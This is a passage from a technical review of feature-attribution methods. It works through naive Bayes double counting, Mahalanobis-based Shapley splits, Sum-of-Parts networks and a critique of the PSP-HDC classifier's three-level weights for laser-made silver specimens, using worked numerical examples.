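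Weight of evidence can also test an explanation. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, run LIME or SHAP repeatedly on one case and measure how strongly the runs support the claim that certain variables are relevant. For example, if 18 of 20 runs select the same three variables, the odds of the claim rise from 1:7 to 9:1, a weight of evidence of log 63 = 4.1. When the claim comes from the average of those runs, a high score shows that the explanation is repeatable, but not that it is correct.

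### Naive Bayes and duplicated variables

A naive Bayes classifier avoids the problem of order by treating the variables as independent within each class:

$$\text{log-odds} = \text{prior log-odds} + \sum_j \log \frac{P(x_j \mid h)}{P(x_j \mid h')}$$

This sum is always exact for the classifier's own score. But if the variables are dependent, the score can be wrong.

Suppose 20 percent of a clinic's patients have flu, so the odds are 1:4, and a fever doubles them to 1:2, or 33 percent. If the records contain the fever twice, once as a symptom and once as a temperature above 38 °C, naive Bayes doubles the odds twice, to 1:1, or 50 percent. In natural log-odds, each copy of the fever contributes 0.69, and the two contributions add up to the classifier's 1.39, but the actual evidence is only 0.69.

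Noé and colleagues describe a property, calibration, that exposes this kind of error. A score is calibrated if observing the score supplies an amount of evidence equal to the score itself. A calibrated score of 1.39 would be four times as common among flu patients as among the others, but here it is only twice as common. Calibrated evidence that is normally distributed within a class must also have a variance twice the size of its mean. In the suppressor example, the evidence from $x_1$ alone has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 in the first class. Counting $x_1$ twice gives a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, so the resulting evidence is not calibrated.

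A common remedy for double counting is to multiply each variable's term by a weight. Zaidi, Cerquides and colleagues (2013), in *Alleviating Naive Bayes Attribute Independence Assumption by Attribute Weighting*, point out that the double counting disappears if the weights of identical variables add to 1. They trace the idea to a 1976 study of acute abdominal pain by Hilden and Bjerregaard, which used one weight for all symptoms. The best weight was as low as 0.3, and Hilden and Bjerregaard suggested that only three out of ten symptoms provided independent information.

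Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, use a version of naive Bayes with a separate weight for each variable. They show that a variable's Shapley value equals its weighted term minus that term's average over the training data, so the attribution requires no sampling. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) had derived the formula by assuming that variables are independent within each class.

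The weights come from a training method designed for datasets with around 10,000 variables (Hue and Boullé, 2024, *Fractional Naive Bayes (FNB)*). It chooses weights between 0 and 1 that fit the data well, with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. An earlier method averaged many classifiers that each used some of the variables, so almost every variable had a non-zero weight.

For exact copies, the fit depends only on the sum of their weights, so the penalty determines how that sum is split. Hue and Boullé's penalty rises fastest near zero, so one weight of 1 is penalized less than two weights of 0.5 if the two variables have the same penalty rate. This favors keeping one copy and dropping the other. In the flu example, one fever variable would get about 0.69 and the other zero, although about 0.35 each would give the same group total and the same predictions.

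Lemaire and Clérot tested whether cases with similar attributions belong to the same class. They assigned each case the class of its nearest neighbor by attribution, which was correct 83.1 percent of the time across 12 datasets. Two other measures of similarity gave 82.6 and 82.3 percent, and the differences were not statistically significant. They did not test duplicated variables directly.

Weights can correct double counting, but they can't recover a suppressor's contribution. In the suppressor example, the naive Bayes term for $x_2$ is zero, so it stays zero under any weight. For the case above, naive Bayes gives a total of 2.00, all of it from $x_1$, when the actual evidence is 3.33.

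With three or more classes, the sum is exact when one class is compared with one other class. It is exact for one class against all the others combined only if the variables are independent within that mixture, which is usually false even if they are independent within each class. Lemaire and Clérot explicitly add this independence as an assumption.

### Gaussian classifiers and the Mahalanobis distance

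A Gaussian classifier assumes that each class follows a multivariate normal distribution, so it can account for correlation. It uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from a class average while allowing for the variances and correlations of the variables:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the class average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which contains the variances and covariances. The logarithm of the normal density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$ plus a constant, so for two equally common classes

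$$\text{log-odds} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_2^2 - D_1^2\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|}$$

If the classes have the same covariance matrix, the last term is zero and the squares and products of the variables cancel. The classifier is then linear, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$, which are 5.56 and −4.44 in the suppressor example.

The distances can also be divided before subtracting them. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, wanted to explain why a case is unusual. They treat the squared distance as the total to be shared and set missing variables to their averages. Let $\omega_{jk}$ be the entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Written out, $D^2$ contains a squared term for each variable and a cross term for each pair. Each variable's Shapley value is its own squared term plus half of every cross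 term it appears in:

$$\phi_k = (x_k - \mu_k)\sum_j (x_j - \mu_j)\,\omega_{jk}$$

The formula replaces a calculation over all subsets of variables. A share can be negative if a variable's value makes the rest of the case look less unusual.

In the suppressor example, $\omega_{11} = \omega_{22} = 2.78$ and $\omega_{12} = -2.22$. The case (1, 0.5) differs from the first class average by (0, 0.5) and from the second by (2, 0.5). Its squared distance from the first class divides into 0 for $x_1$ and 0.69 for $x_2$, and its squared distance from the second into 8.89 and −1.53. Subtracting the first class's parts from the second's and halving the results gives +4.44 for $x_1$ and −1.11 for $x_2$. These also add up to 3.33, so this is a third exact division.

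Setting a variable to its average gives the same distance as leaving it out only if the variable is uncorrelated with the others, although Mayrhofer and Filzmoser state the equality without this condition. In the example, $x_1$ is 2 away from the second class's average. The squared distance is 11.1 if $x_2$ is set to its average, but 4 if $x_2$ is left out. Leaving variables out gives the same shares as averaging the chain rule over both orders.

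Four ways to treat a missing variable therefore give four exact divisions of the same 3.33:

| Treatment of the missing variable | Evidence with only $x_1$ | Evidence with only $x_2$ | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to its overall average (the weights) | 5.56 | −2.22 | +5.56 | −2.22 |
| Set to each class's average (Mahalanobis) | 5.56 | 0 | +4.44 | −1.11 |
| Conditional replacement | 4.71 | 0 | +4.02 | −0.69 |
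| Left out (chain rule) | 2.00 | 0 | +2.67 | +0.67 |

The shares in every row add up to the decision, so checking the sum can't identify the right row. The weights suit someone who wants to know how the output would change if $x_2$ changed and $x_1$ did not, and the chain rule suits someone who wants to know what measuring $x_2$ added. A report can give the group total of 3.33 without choosing a method, but it should name the method if it divides that total.

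Putting variables into nested groups does not change their shares of the Mahalanobis total, unlike in the earlier 12-unit game. This is because the total contains no interactions among three or more variables, and Shapley and Owen values both split a two-variable interaction in half.

Mayrhofer, Radojičić and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data*, apply the same idea to several variables recorded over time. They give each variable a share of the squared distance in each time interval. An analyst can add these shares over all intervals to get a variable's total, or over all variables to get an interval's total, without recalculating them. Half the difference between two classes' distances can be divided in the same way.

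### Classes with different covariances

If the covariance matrices differ, the squares and products no longer cancel, and the log-odds can contain interactions. For a variable $j$ in group $A$ and a variable $k$ in group $B$, the product $x_jx_k$ has the coefficient $\omega^{(2)}_{jk} - \omega^{(1)}_{jk}$, where the superscripts refer to the two classes. These interaction terms belong to neither group alone. They vanish if the groups are independent within each class, or if each $\omega_{jk}$ is the same in both classes.

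Suppose two variables each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes, but their correlation is 0.8 in the first class and −0.8 in the second. Neither variable alone provides any evidence about the class, but together they give log-odds of $4.44x_1x_2$, which is +4.44 at (1, 1) and −4.44 at (1, −1).

If the variables are in different groups, the Mahalanobis division gives each group half of the 4.44. The split is exact, but a reader could take it to mean that each group supports the first class independently. As with any large interaction between groups, it is better to list the 4.44 separately or merge the groups. The term with the determinants $|\Sigma_1|$ and $|\Sigma_2|$ doesn't depend on the case, so it belongs with the prior log-odds.

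### Sum-of-Parts networks

The classifiers so far have simple formulas. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a neural network whose output is a sum of terms, one for each group of variables. To justify using groups, the paper proves that when a network assigns a separate contribution to each variable, there are functions for which those contributions can't correctly predict what happens when some variables are restored to a blank input.

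The variables in You et al.'s theorem are multiplied together, so the problem comes from interaction and not dependence, although the paper describes it as a problem of correlated variables. Suppose the score is $x_1x_2$ and the case is (1, 1). Starting with both variables at 0, restoring either one alone leaves the score at 0, while restoring both raises it to 1. If each variable has its own contribution, $a_1$ or $a_2$, the errors for restoring the first, the second and both are $|a_1|$, $|a_2|$ and $|1 - a_1 - a_2|$, which add up to at least 1. A group containing both variables has no error, because its contribution of 1 counts only when both are present. If the score were $x_1 + x_2$, single contributions would have no error, however correlated the variables were.

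In general, a sum of $m$ products needs at most $m$ groups to reach zero error. For single variables, You et al. calculate that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of variables. The total covers every subset of variables, and the number of subsets also grows exponentially, so the average error per subset can still be small. One of their examples is a sum of two products that share a third of the variables. With nine variables, giving every variable a contribution of zero produces a total error of 16 over 512 subsets, an average of about 0.03.

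The theorem also concerns the accuracy of the contributions, not of the predictions. A network that can adjust its weights to the whole input can predict perfectly and still have contributions that fail this test. The theorem is therefore a good reason to explain interacting variables as groups, but it doesn't establish why earlier networks of this type were less accurate.

Sum-of-Parts converts an existing network in three steps:

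1. A trainable module scores the parts of the input, such as patches of an image or words of a text, and forms up to 20 groups. Each group keeps the highest-scoring 20 percent of the parts, and groups can overlap.
2. The original network, which stays unchanged, makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked.
3. A second trainable module gives each group a weight, often zero. The final score is the weighted sum of the groups' predictions.

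Training uses only the correct answers, so nobody has to specify the groups. You et al. compared the result with 14 alternatives. Most used a post-hoc method to select the top 20 percent of the input and passed only that part to the original network.

| Task | Original network | Sum-of-Parts | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (error rate) | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter (mean squared error) | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
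| Answering questions about a text (error rate) | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

Sum-of-Parts matched or beat the alternatives on all three tasks, but it could combine up to 20 groups, while most of the alternatives had one. On photographs, requiring an exact sum raised the error rate to almost three times that of the original network. Using five groups was about as accurate as using 20, but using two raised the error rate by 6 percentage points.

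The learned groups matched the outlines of objects better than the alternatives did, with an average overlap of 0.63 compared with 0.51 for the next best. The object made up 65 percent of the groups when the prediction was correct and 57 percent when it was wrong.

A possible flaw in this design is that the first module could recognize the object and signal the answer through the shape of the groups. You and colleagues tested for this by training another network to predict the class from the groups' outlines alone. Its accuracy was 0.1 percent, no better than chance, compared with 13.4 percent for the selections from one of the post-hoc methods. This is good evidence against a simple signal of that kind.

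The groups are still not independent pieces of evidence. The first module uses the whole input to choose them, and the second sets each group's weight by comparing that group with the others. Changing a patch outside a group can therefore change that group's contribution. The sum is exact for the given input, but we can't use it to work out what the score would be if one group were missing.

### ECSEL

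*ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) presents a classifier that multiplies variables instead of adding them. Each class's score is a sum of one or more terms of the form $\alpha\,x_1^{\beta_1}x_2^{\beta_2}\cdots$, with all variables rescaled to be positive. If a class has only one term and its coefficient is positive, the logarithm of its score is an exact sum in which each variable contributes $\beta_j \log x_j$.

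That sum divides the logarithm of a score, not the log-odds. ECSEL converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, so the log-odds between two classes are the difference between their scores. Suppose one class has the score $x_1x_2$ and the other always has the score 1. When the variables change from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the logarithm of the first score rises by log 2 + log 3, which splits exactly between the two variables. The log-odds rise from 0 to 5, and $x_1$ accounts for 1 of the 5 if it changes first but 3 if it changes second.

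If a class has several terms, even the logarithm of its score no longer divides exactly among the variables, because the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. In that case, Lumadjeng and colleagues approximate each variable's contribution from the slope of the score at a reference case.

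## A three-level attribution in a materials experiment

Ge and colleagues built PSP-HDC, a classifier, to sort laser-made silver structures by electrical resistance. PSP stands for process, structure and property, and HDC for hyperdimensional computing, which represents every measurement and every class as a vector with thousands of entries. The classifier's attributions at all three levels come from the same kind of vectors as its decisions, but they don't sum to the evidence for those decisions.

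### Sixty silver specimens

The laser makes each structure by converting dissolved silver nitrate into solid silver. Ge and colleagues used three silver nitrate concentrations (5, 10 and 15 percent), two laser powers, two spacings between scan lines and five scan speeds. They made one specimen for each of the 60 combinations but later excluded two because the microscope images were at the wrong scale, which left 58.

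They then measured the content of four elements and 17 properties of the pores in each specimen. With the four process settings, this gives 25 variables, which they sorted into four groups by physical meaning:

- **Process:** silver nitrate concentration, laser power, line spacing and scan speed
- **Composition:** the proportions of silver, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen by weight
- **Morphological I:** porosity (the fraction of the area taken up by pores) and the number of pores
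- **Morphological II:** the other pore measurements, such as the average pore radius and the standard deviation of pore area

The outcome is sheet resistance, the resistance of a square patch of the film. It ranged from 0.6 to 48,860 ohms in 44 specimens and was too high to measure in the other 16. On a logarithmic scale, the widest gap between measured values runs from 124 to 553 ohms, and Ge and colleagues divided the specimens into two classes at 260 ohms, in the middle of that gap. This put 35 of the original 60 specimens in the low-resistance class and 25 in the high-resistance class. Although the gap separates the classes in resistance, Ge and colleagues report that they overlap in the input variables and that some specimens are borderline.

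No single variable separates the classes. Resistance tends to rise with scan speed, but most specimens at 5 percent concentration barely conduct at any speed. Wider line spacing makes resistance more consistent at 10 percent and less consistent at 15 percent. Porosity doesn't separate the classes either, because a few large pores can take up the same area as many small ones but may block the current differently.

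Engineers often combine three of the process settings into one number, the energy delivered per unit area (power divided by the product of speed and spacing). Ge and colleagues kept the settings separate because different combinations with the same energy can produce different chemical results.

### Adding and multiplying long vectors

In hyperdimensional computing, each entry of a vector contributes slightly to representing all the information at once, so no entry stands for a particular fact (Stock, Taelman and colleagues, 2024, *Hyperdimensional computing*). The method retrieves information by comparing whole vectors, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

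Long vectors are useful because unrelated ones are easy to tell apart. *HDMark* (Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard deviation of the similarity between two random vectors with $D$ entries as $1/\sqrt{D}$. For the 5,000-entry vectors that Ge and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 0.014.

To show the two ways to combine vectors, let $a = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $b = (1, -1, 1, -1)$, which have a similarity of 0.

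- **Addition** gives $(2, 0, 0, -2)$, which has a similarity of 0.71 to both $a$ and $b$.
- **Elementwise multiplication** gives $(1, -1, -1, 1)$, which has a similarity of 0 to both.

A vector's contribution to a product depends on all the other vectors, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) points out, while its contribution to a sum is the same whatever the others are. Products can therefore represent interaction. For example, reversing the sign of only one of $a$ and $b$ reverses their product, while reversing both leaves it unchanged, which is the same pattern as the two coin flips that matter only jointly.

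### From a specimen to a decision

PSP-HDC classifies a specimen in six steps:

1. It rescales each variable so that the lowest value in the training data becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result $\tilde x_j$.
2. It multiplies $\tilde x_j$ by a list of 32 trained numbers, $e_j$, which belongs to that variable. A fixed random matrix $B$ expands the result to 5,000 entries, and the function tanh keeps each entry between −1 and 1:
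$$h_j = \tanh(\tilde x_j\, e_j^\top B)$$
3. It adds up the vectors of the variables in each group $G_k$ and rescales the sum to length 1:
$$n_k = \operatorname{norm}\Big(\sum_{j \in G_k} h_j\Big)$$
4. It multiplies each group's vector, element by element, by the vectors of the groups that point to it in a graph drawn from expert knowledge, such as one with an arrow from process to composition. A group with no incoming arrows stays as it is. Call the result $\tilde n_k$.
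5. It adds up the results and rescales again, which gives the specimen's vector $h = \operatorname{norm}(\sum_k \tilde n_k)$.
6. It compares $h$ with a prototype for each class and picks the class with the more similar one. The prototype $m_c$ is the sum of the vectors of all training specimens in class $c$, rescaled to length 1.

The rescaling in step 3 stops a large group from dominating. *Designing vector-symbolic architectures for biomedical applications* (Cumbo, Chicco and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for patient records, where 50 laboratory results could otherwise outweigh a single diagnosis. But the rescaling also discards information, since a group's vector hardly changes if every rescaled value in the group doubles.

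Training adjusts only the lists $e_j$, which contain 800 numbers in total. Some hyperdimensional classifiers also move a prototype whenever they misclassify a training case. Ge and colleagues left this step out because prototypes built from so few specimens could drift.

The classifier converts similarities to probabilities with a softmax, so the log-odds of one class against the other are the difference between the two similarities, $h \cdot m_1 - h \cdot m_2$. This difference can't exceed 2, so the classifier never assigns a probability above 88 percent.

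### Accuracy

Ge and colleagues compared PSP-HDC with eight other classifiers on 1,000 random splits of the specimens, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. PSP-HDC had an average accuracy of 0.910, compared with 0.885 for the best alternative, a support vector machine. Each test set has only 12 specimens, so PSP-HDC classified about one more specimen correctly in every three test sets.

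The lead may be smaller than it looks. Ge and colleagues tried 125 combinations of training settings and judged them by test accuracy on random splits of the same specimens. They describe no similar search over settings for the alternatives. The combination they chose was not among the ten best, so it scored at most 0.902 in that search, but 0.910 in the final comparison. They attribute such differences to the choice of splits. But each score is based on 1,000 splits, and the gap is about two and a half times its standard error.

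A harder test trained the classifiers without one concentration, power or spacing and then tested them on the specimens made with it. Here the average accuracies were 0.896 for PSP-HDC and 0.845 for naive Bayes, the best alternative overall. The corresponding numbers of correct decisions are small:

| Left out of training | Specimens tested | Correct, PSP-HDC | Correct, best alternative in that test |
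|---|---|---|---|
| 5% concentration | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| 10% concentration | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 15% concentration | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| 50 mW power | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| 75 mW power | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 µm spacing | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 µm spacing | 29 | 25 | 25 |

PSP-HDC was never worse than the best alternative, but each of its three wins was by one specimen. The best alternative changed from test to test, so PSP-HDC has an advantage in consistency. It got 156 of the 174 decisions right, compared with 147 for naive Bayes.

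Ge and colleagues describe the relation between the variables and resistance as dominated by interaction, which is hard to reconcile with the results for the simpler classifiers. Naive Bayes and logistic regression have additive log-odds, yet they scored 0.882 and 0.879 on the random splits. Classifying the specimens requires several variables, but most of the accuracy seems achievable without any interaction in the log-odds. The pore and composition measurements may already reflect how the process settings interacted.

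The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because none of the alternatives was a version of PSP-HDC without it.

### The three sets of weights

To compute attributions, Ge and colleagues build a prototype for each component (a variable or a group) in each class. The prototype of variable $j$ in class $c$ is the sum of its vectors $h_j$ over the class's training specimens, rescaled to length 1. A group's prototype is the same kind of sum over its vectors $n_k$, taken before any multiplication.

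Let $a_{c,g,\ell}$ be the similarity between component $g$'s prototype in class $c$ and the overall prototype of class $\ell$. The component's score for class $c$ is

$$q_{c,g} = \frac{\exp(\beta\, a_{c,g,c})}{\sum_{\ell} \exp(\beta\, a_{c,g,\ell})}$$

Here $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the score responds to differences in similarity. The component's weight is its score as a share of all the scores at the same level:

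$$\alpha_{c,g} = \frac{q_{c,g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{c,g'}}$$

Applying this formula to all the variables gives the variable-level weights, and applying it to the groups gives the group-level weights. For the within-group weights, the formula compares each member's prototype with the group's prototypes in the two classes instead of the overall class prototypes. These weights sum to 1 within each group.

Ge and colleagues averaged the weights over the 1,000 random splits. At the variable level, no single variable dominated either class. For high resistance, silver nitrate concentration had the larger weight among the process settings, and measures of how much pore size varies also had larger weights. For low resistance, more of the weight was on composition.

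At the group level, Composition had the largest weight for low resistance, followed by Morphological I. For high resistance, Morphological II had the largest weight, and the Process group's weight was greater than it was for low resistance. Within the groups, the weights emphasized these variables:

| Group | Low resistance | High resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Scan speed | Silver nitrate concentration |
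| Composition | Silver, carbon and nitrogen, with less weight on oxygen | Oxygen |
| Morphological I | Number of pores | Porosity |
| Morphological II | A balance of averages and measures of variation | Variation in pore area and radius |

Some of this agrees with the raw data. High resistance is common at 5 percent concentration, and slow scans produce low resistance more often. But plots of one variable at a time already show both patterns, so the agreement only weakly supports a three-level method.

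Averaging over the splits reduces the noise from how the specimens were divided. It can't show how much the weights would change with 58 new specimens, because any two training sets share about 80 percent of their specimens.

### Uninformative components still get large weights

Suppose $\beta = 1$, and one component has a similarity of 0.6 to its own class's prototype and 0.2 to the other's. Its score is 0.60. A second component is equally similar to both prototypes, so it does not help distinguish the classes, and its score is 0.50. After normalization, the informative component gets 54.5 percent of the weight and the uninformative one gets 45.5 percent.

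Raising $\beta$ reduces the uninformative component's weight, but never below a third, because its score stays at 0.50 while the informative component's score approaches 1. The weights also can't be negative. A component with similarities of 0.2 and 0.6 favors the other class but still scores 0.40 and gets a positive weight.

The training results suggest how much this compresses the real weights. When Ge and colleagues left out the 10 percent specimens, the average score after training was about 0.66 for variables and 0.72 for groups. At those averages, a useless variable would get a weight of 3.0 percent, when the average for all 25 is 4 percent, and a useless group would get 17 percent, when the average is 25 percent. A reader who takes the weights as shares of the evidence would therefore greatly overrate the least informative components.

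Ge and colleagues also use these scores to measure training progress, through two quantities they call memory alignment and separation. Alignment is a component's score for its own class, and separation is that score minus its highest score for any other class. With two classes, separation adds no information because it equals 2 × alignment − 1.

### The levels do not fit together

The weights at each level sum to 1 whether the log-odds are 0.01 or 1.5, so they can't be shares of the log-odds. A group's weight also isn't the sum of its members' weights. For example, if no component carried any information, every score would be 0.50, so each of the four groups would get 25 percent and each of the 25 variables would get 4 percent. The weights of the two variables in Morphological I would then sum to 8 percent, and those in Morphological II would sum to 60 percent if it contains 15 variables.

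Multiplying a group's weight by a member's within-group weight doesn't give the member's variable-level weight either, because the within-group weights use different prototypes. A variable can dominate its group by resembling the group's prototype, even if the group contributes little to the decision.

All three sets of weights describe a class, so a manufacturer who wants to know why one specimen has high resistance gets the same answer as for every other high-resistance specimen.

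### The middle of the range

Comparing a variable's weights between classes is also risky. A variable's vector points in nearly the same direction for all values above the middle of its range, and in the opposite direction for all values below it. Its prototype in a class therefore shows little more than whether the class average is above or below the middle.

For example, suppose a variable's average is 30 percent of the way up its range in one class and 40 percent in the other. Both averages are below the middle, so the variable has nearly the same prototype in both classes, and its two scores must add up to about 1, such as 0.60 and 0.40. Now suppose the averages are 45 and 55 percent, which are just as far apart but on either side of the middle. The two prototypes are then opposites, and the two scores are equal, such as 0.60 and 0.60.

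This could explain the result for the Process group. The five scan speeds average 230 µm/s, below the middle of their range, 275. If both classes have averages below 275, scan speed must score higher for one class than for the other. The three concentrations are evenly spaced around 10 percent, and the classes probably fall on opposite sides of it, which would give concentration equal scores for both classes. Scan speed could then rank first for low resistance and concentration for high resistance because of the speeds chosen for the experiment. Checking this would require the average speed in each class, which Ge and colleagues do not report.

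### Products can hide a group

The weights have a more serious problem if the classifier multiplies groups. Suppose there are two groups, each with a high or low state, and the class depends on whether the states match. Let $a$ and $-a$ represent the high and low states of the first group, and $b$ and $-b$ those of the second. All four combinations are equally common.

The product is $a \odot b$ (elementwise multiplication) when the states match and $-(a \odot b)$ when they don't. With the product rescaled to the same length as the group vectors, the two class prototypes are opposites, and the classifier assigns every specimen to the right class with log-odds of ±1.41. But within each class, each group is high in half the specimens and low in the other half, so its own vectors cancel. Both groups therefore score 0.50, the same as a group with no effect on the class.

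The product still contains the information. Stock and colleagues note that such multiplication is often reversible. For vectors of 1s and −1s, multiplying the product of $a$ and $b$ by $a$ gives $b$. An attribution could reverse the multiplication to recover a hidden group, but Ge and colleagues use a formula that compares the group's original vector directly with the class prototype.

Ge and colleagues present multiplication along the graph as central to the method, but it is unclear whether the silver experiment used it. Their diagram of the experiment shows only addition, and they do not list which groups the arrows connect.

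The size of the products also suggests that the experiment used only addition, unless Ge and colleagues rescaled the products without mentioning it. A group vector of length 1 with 5,000 entries has a typical entry of about 0.014. Multiplying two unrelated vectors of this kind gives a vector of length about 0.014, which the published formula adds to the rest without rescaling. If the arrows ran from process to structure, the Process group would be added at full length, about 70 times that of any structure group, and the structure groups would hardly affect the decision.

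If the experiment used addition alone, the weights can at least reflect the effects of whole groups. But the directed graph then only sorted the variables into groups, so the results can't support the claim that it captured how process affects structure.

### An exact sum for the additive version

With addition alone, the log-odds divide exactly among groups and then among their members. Let $r_k$ be the length of group $k$'s sum before rescaling, and $Z$ the length of the specimen's sum before rescaling. The specimen's vector is then $h = \sum_k \sum_{j \in G_k} h_j/(Z r_k)$, so

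$$\text{log-odds} = h \cdot (m_1 - m_2) = \sum_k \sum_{j \in G_k} \frac{h_j \cdot (m_1 - m_2)}{Z\, r_k}$$

Each term in the inner sum is one variable's contribution, and a group's contribution is the sum of its members' terms. This gives signed attributions at all three levels for each specimen. Averaging the terms over the specimens in a class gives a class-level attribution that is also additive.

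An example with only two entries per vector shows how far the published weights can be from this sum. Group A contains variables 1 and 2, with vectors $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$ in every specimen of both classes. Group B contains variable 3, with the vector $(1, 0)$ in the first class and $(-1, 0)$ in the second. Only variable 3 distinguishes the classes. The class prototypes are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and the log-odds for a specimen of the first class are 1.00. With $\beta = 1$, the results for that class are:

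| | Exact contribution | Published weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | +0.50 | 41% |
| Variable 2 | −0.50 | 15% |
| Variable 3 | +1.00 | 45% |
| Group A | 0.00 | 38% |
| Group B | +1.00 | 62% |

Group A does not help tell the classes apart, but it receives 38 percent of the weight as a group, and its members together receive 55 percent.

The exact sum gives variables 1 and 2 contributions of +0.50 and −0.50 although they never change, because the formula measures each variable from the middle of its range. Subtracting each variable's average contribution over the training data corrects this, as it does for linear classifiers. Variables 1 and 2 then get zero and variable 3 gets +1.00. The corrected contributions sum to the difference between the specimen's log-odds and the average log-odds.

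The sum is exact only for the specimen's actual values. The lengths $r_k$ and $Z$ depend on the other variables, so changing one variable also changes the contributions of the rest. These lengths are almost the only source of interaction between variables in the additive version. Without them, each variable would contribute roughly its rescaled value times a fixed number, as in a linear classifier.

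If the classifier uses products, the log-odds are still a sum with one term for each $\tilde n_k$, but a term that contains a product belongs to several groups jointly. An analyst can report it as an interaction or divide it with the Owen value.

### The missing comparison

Ge and colleagues argue that post-hoc rankings of single variables can't provide this kind of explanation when the variables are correlated, but they didn't test this. They ran no SHAP analysis, calculated no Owen values and didn't measure the loss in accuracy from shuffling a group, for PSP-HDC or the alternatives. Their accuracy results don't test the claim either, because a classifier can be accurate while the weights attached to it are misleading.

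The comparison would have taken little computation, since Shapley values for four groups require evaluating only 16 combinations of groups, and shuffling requires one test per group. If shuffling Composition hardly affected the low-resistance decisions, for example, its top rank for that class would be hard to defend.

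## Testing built-in decompositions against post-hoc explanations

Whether an attribution is built-in or post-hoc is a separate choice from whether it covers single variables or groups. Advocates of built-in methods often compare a grouped built-in decomposition with an ungrouped post-hoc ranking. This changes both choices at once, so any difference could come from the grouping alone.

Suppose the true log-odds are $A + 0.5C$, and the data also contain $B$, an exact copy of $A$. All three variables average zero. A trained classifier computes $0.4A + 0.6B + 0.5C$, which gives the same predictions for every real case. For a case where all three variables equal 1, the attributions are:

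| | Single variables ($A$, $B$, $C$) | Groups ($\{A, B\}$, $C$) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in (weight times value) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| Post-hoc (SHAP, marginal replacement) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| True formula | 1.0, 0, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.5 |

SHAP and the built-in decomposition do equally well with the same groups and equally badly without them. Comparing the grouped decomposition with ungrouped SHAP would make the decomposition look perfect and SHAP look wrong, but only because the decomposition was grouped and SHAP wasn't.

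In their untested argument for PSP-HDC, Ge and colleagues unevenly compare a three-level built-in method with post-hoc rankings of single variables. The Sum-of-Parts comparison by You and colleagues was also uneven, because most of the post-hoc alternatives had only one group.

### What each test can show

Researchers test attributions in five main ways, and coupled inputs can make each of them misleading:

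| Test | What a good result shows | How coupling can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the parts | The attribution leaves out none of the evidence | Many different divisions have the same sum |
| Comparing with a known answer in synthetic data | The model and the method together recover the designed contributions | The model may have learned a different but equally accurate formula |
| Deleting the top-ranked inputs | The model relies on those inputs | A copy can hide the loss, and deletion can create impossible cases |
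| Retraining the model | The attribution does not depend on one training run | Models can use copies differently, so correct attributions can differ |
| Changing the groups | The conclusion does not depend on the units chosen | Some models pass automatically, whether or not the groups make sense |

A useless attribution can easily pass some of these tests. For example, one that gives all the evidence to the variable that comes first alphabetically passes the addition test and produces the same ranking for every retrained model. Conversely, a faithful ranking has to change if retraining changes the weights of $A$ and $B$ from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.3, as in the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues.

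Deletion tests can favor the wrong ranking even when the attributions are exact. Suppose a score is $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.8x_3$, where each variable has variance 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, and $x_3$ is independent of them. The pair accounts for 1.00 of the score's variance and $x_3$ for 0.64. A tester sets one variable after another to its average and records the squared error:

| Order of deletion | After one | After two | After three | Sum |
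|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.64 | 3.17 |
| $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.89 |

A larger sum is better, so putting $x_3$ first scores higher. The result reverses if the tester deletes the pair as a unit, because deleting the pair first causes a drop of 1.00, while deleting $x_3$ first causes a drop of 0.64.

Retraining after each deletion avoids the impossible cases but not the problem of copies. Here, deleting $x_1$ and retraining would not reduce accuracy. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) applies this kind of test to a score called ExCIR, which tends to rank one representative of each correlated group highly, while attributions for single predictions spread the credit among the members. When only a moderate number of inputs can be kept, choosing them by ExCIR preserves accuracy as well as the other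 rankings do, and often better. This makes ExCIR useful for choosing inputs, because a second copy adds nothing, but it doesn't show that the representative deserves all of the group's credit.

### Sea temperatures with known attributions

Krell had earlier found opposite rankings for FogNet at different scales. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) used a problem with a known correct attribution to investigate whether correlation between features makes explanations inaccurate or makes the trained networks differ from one another.

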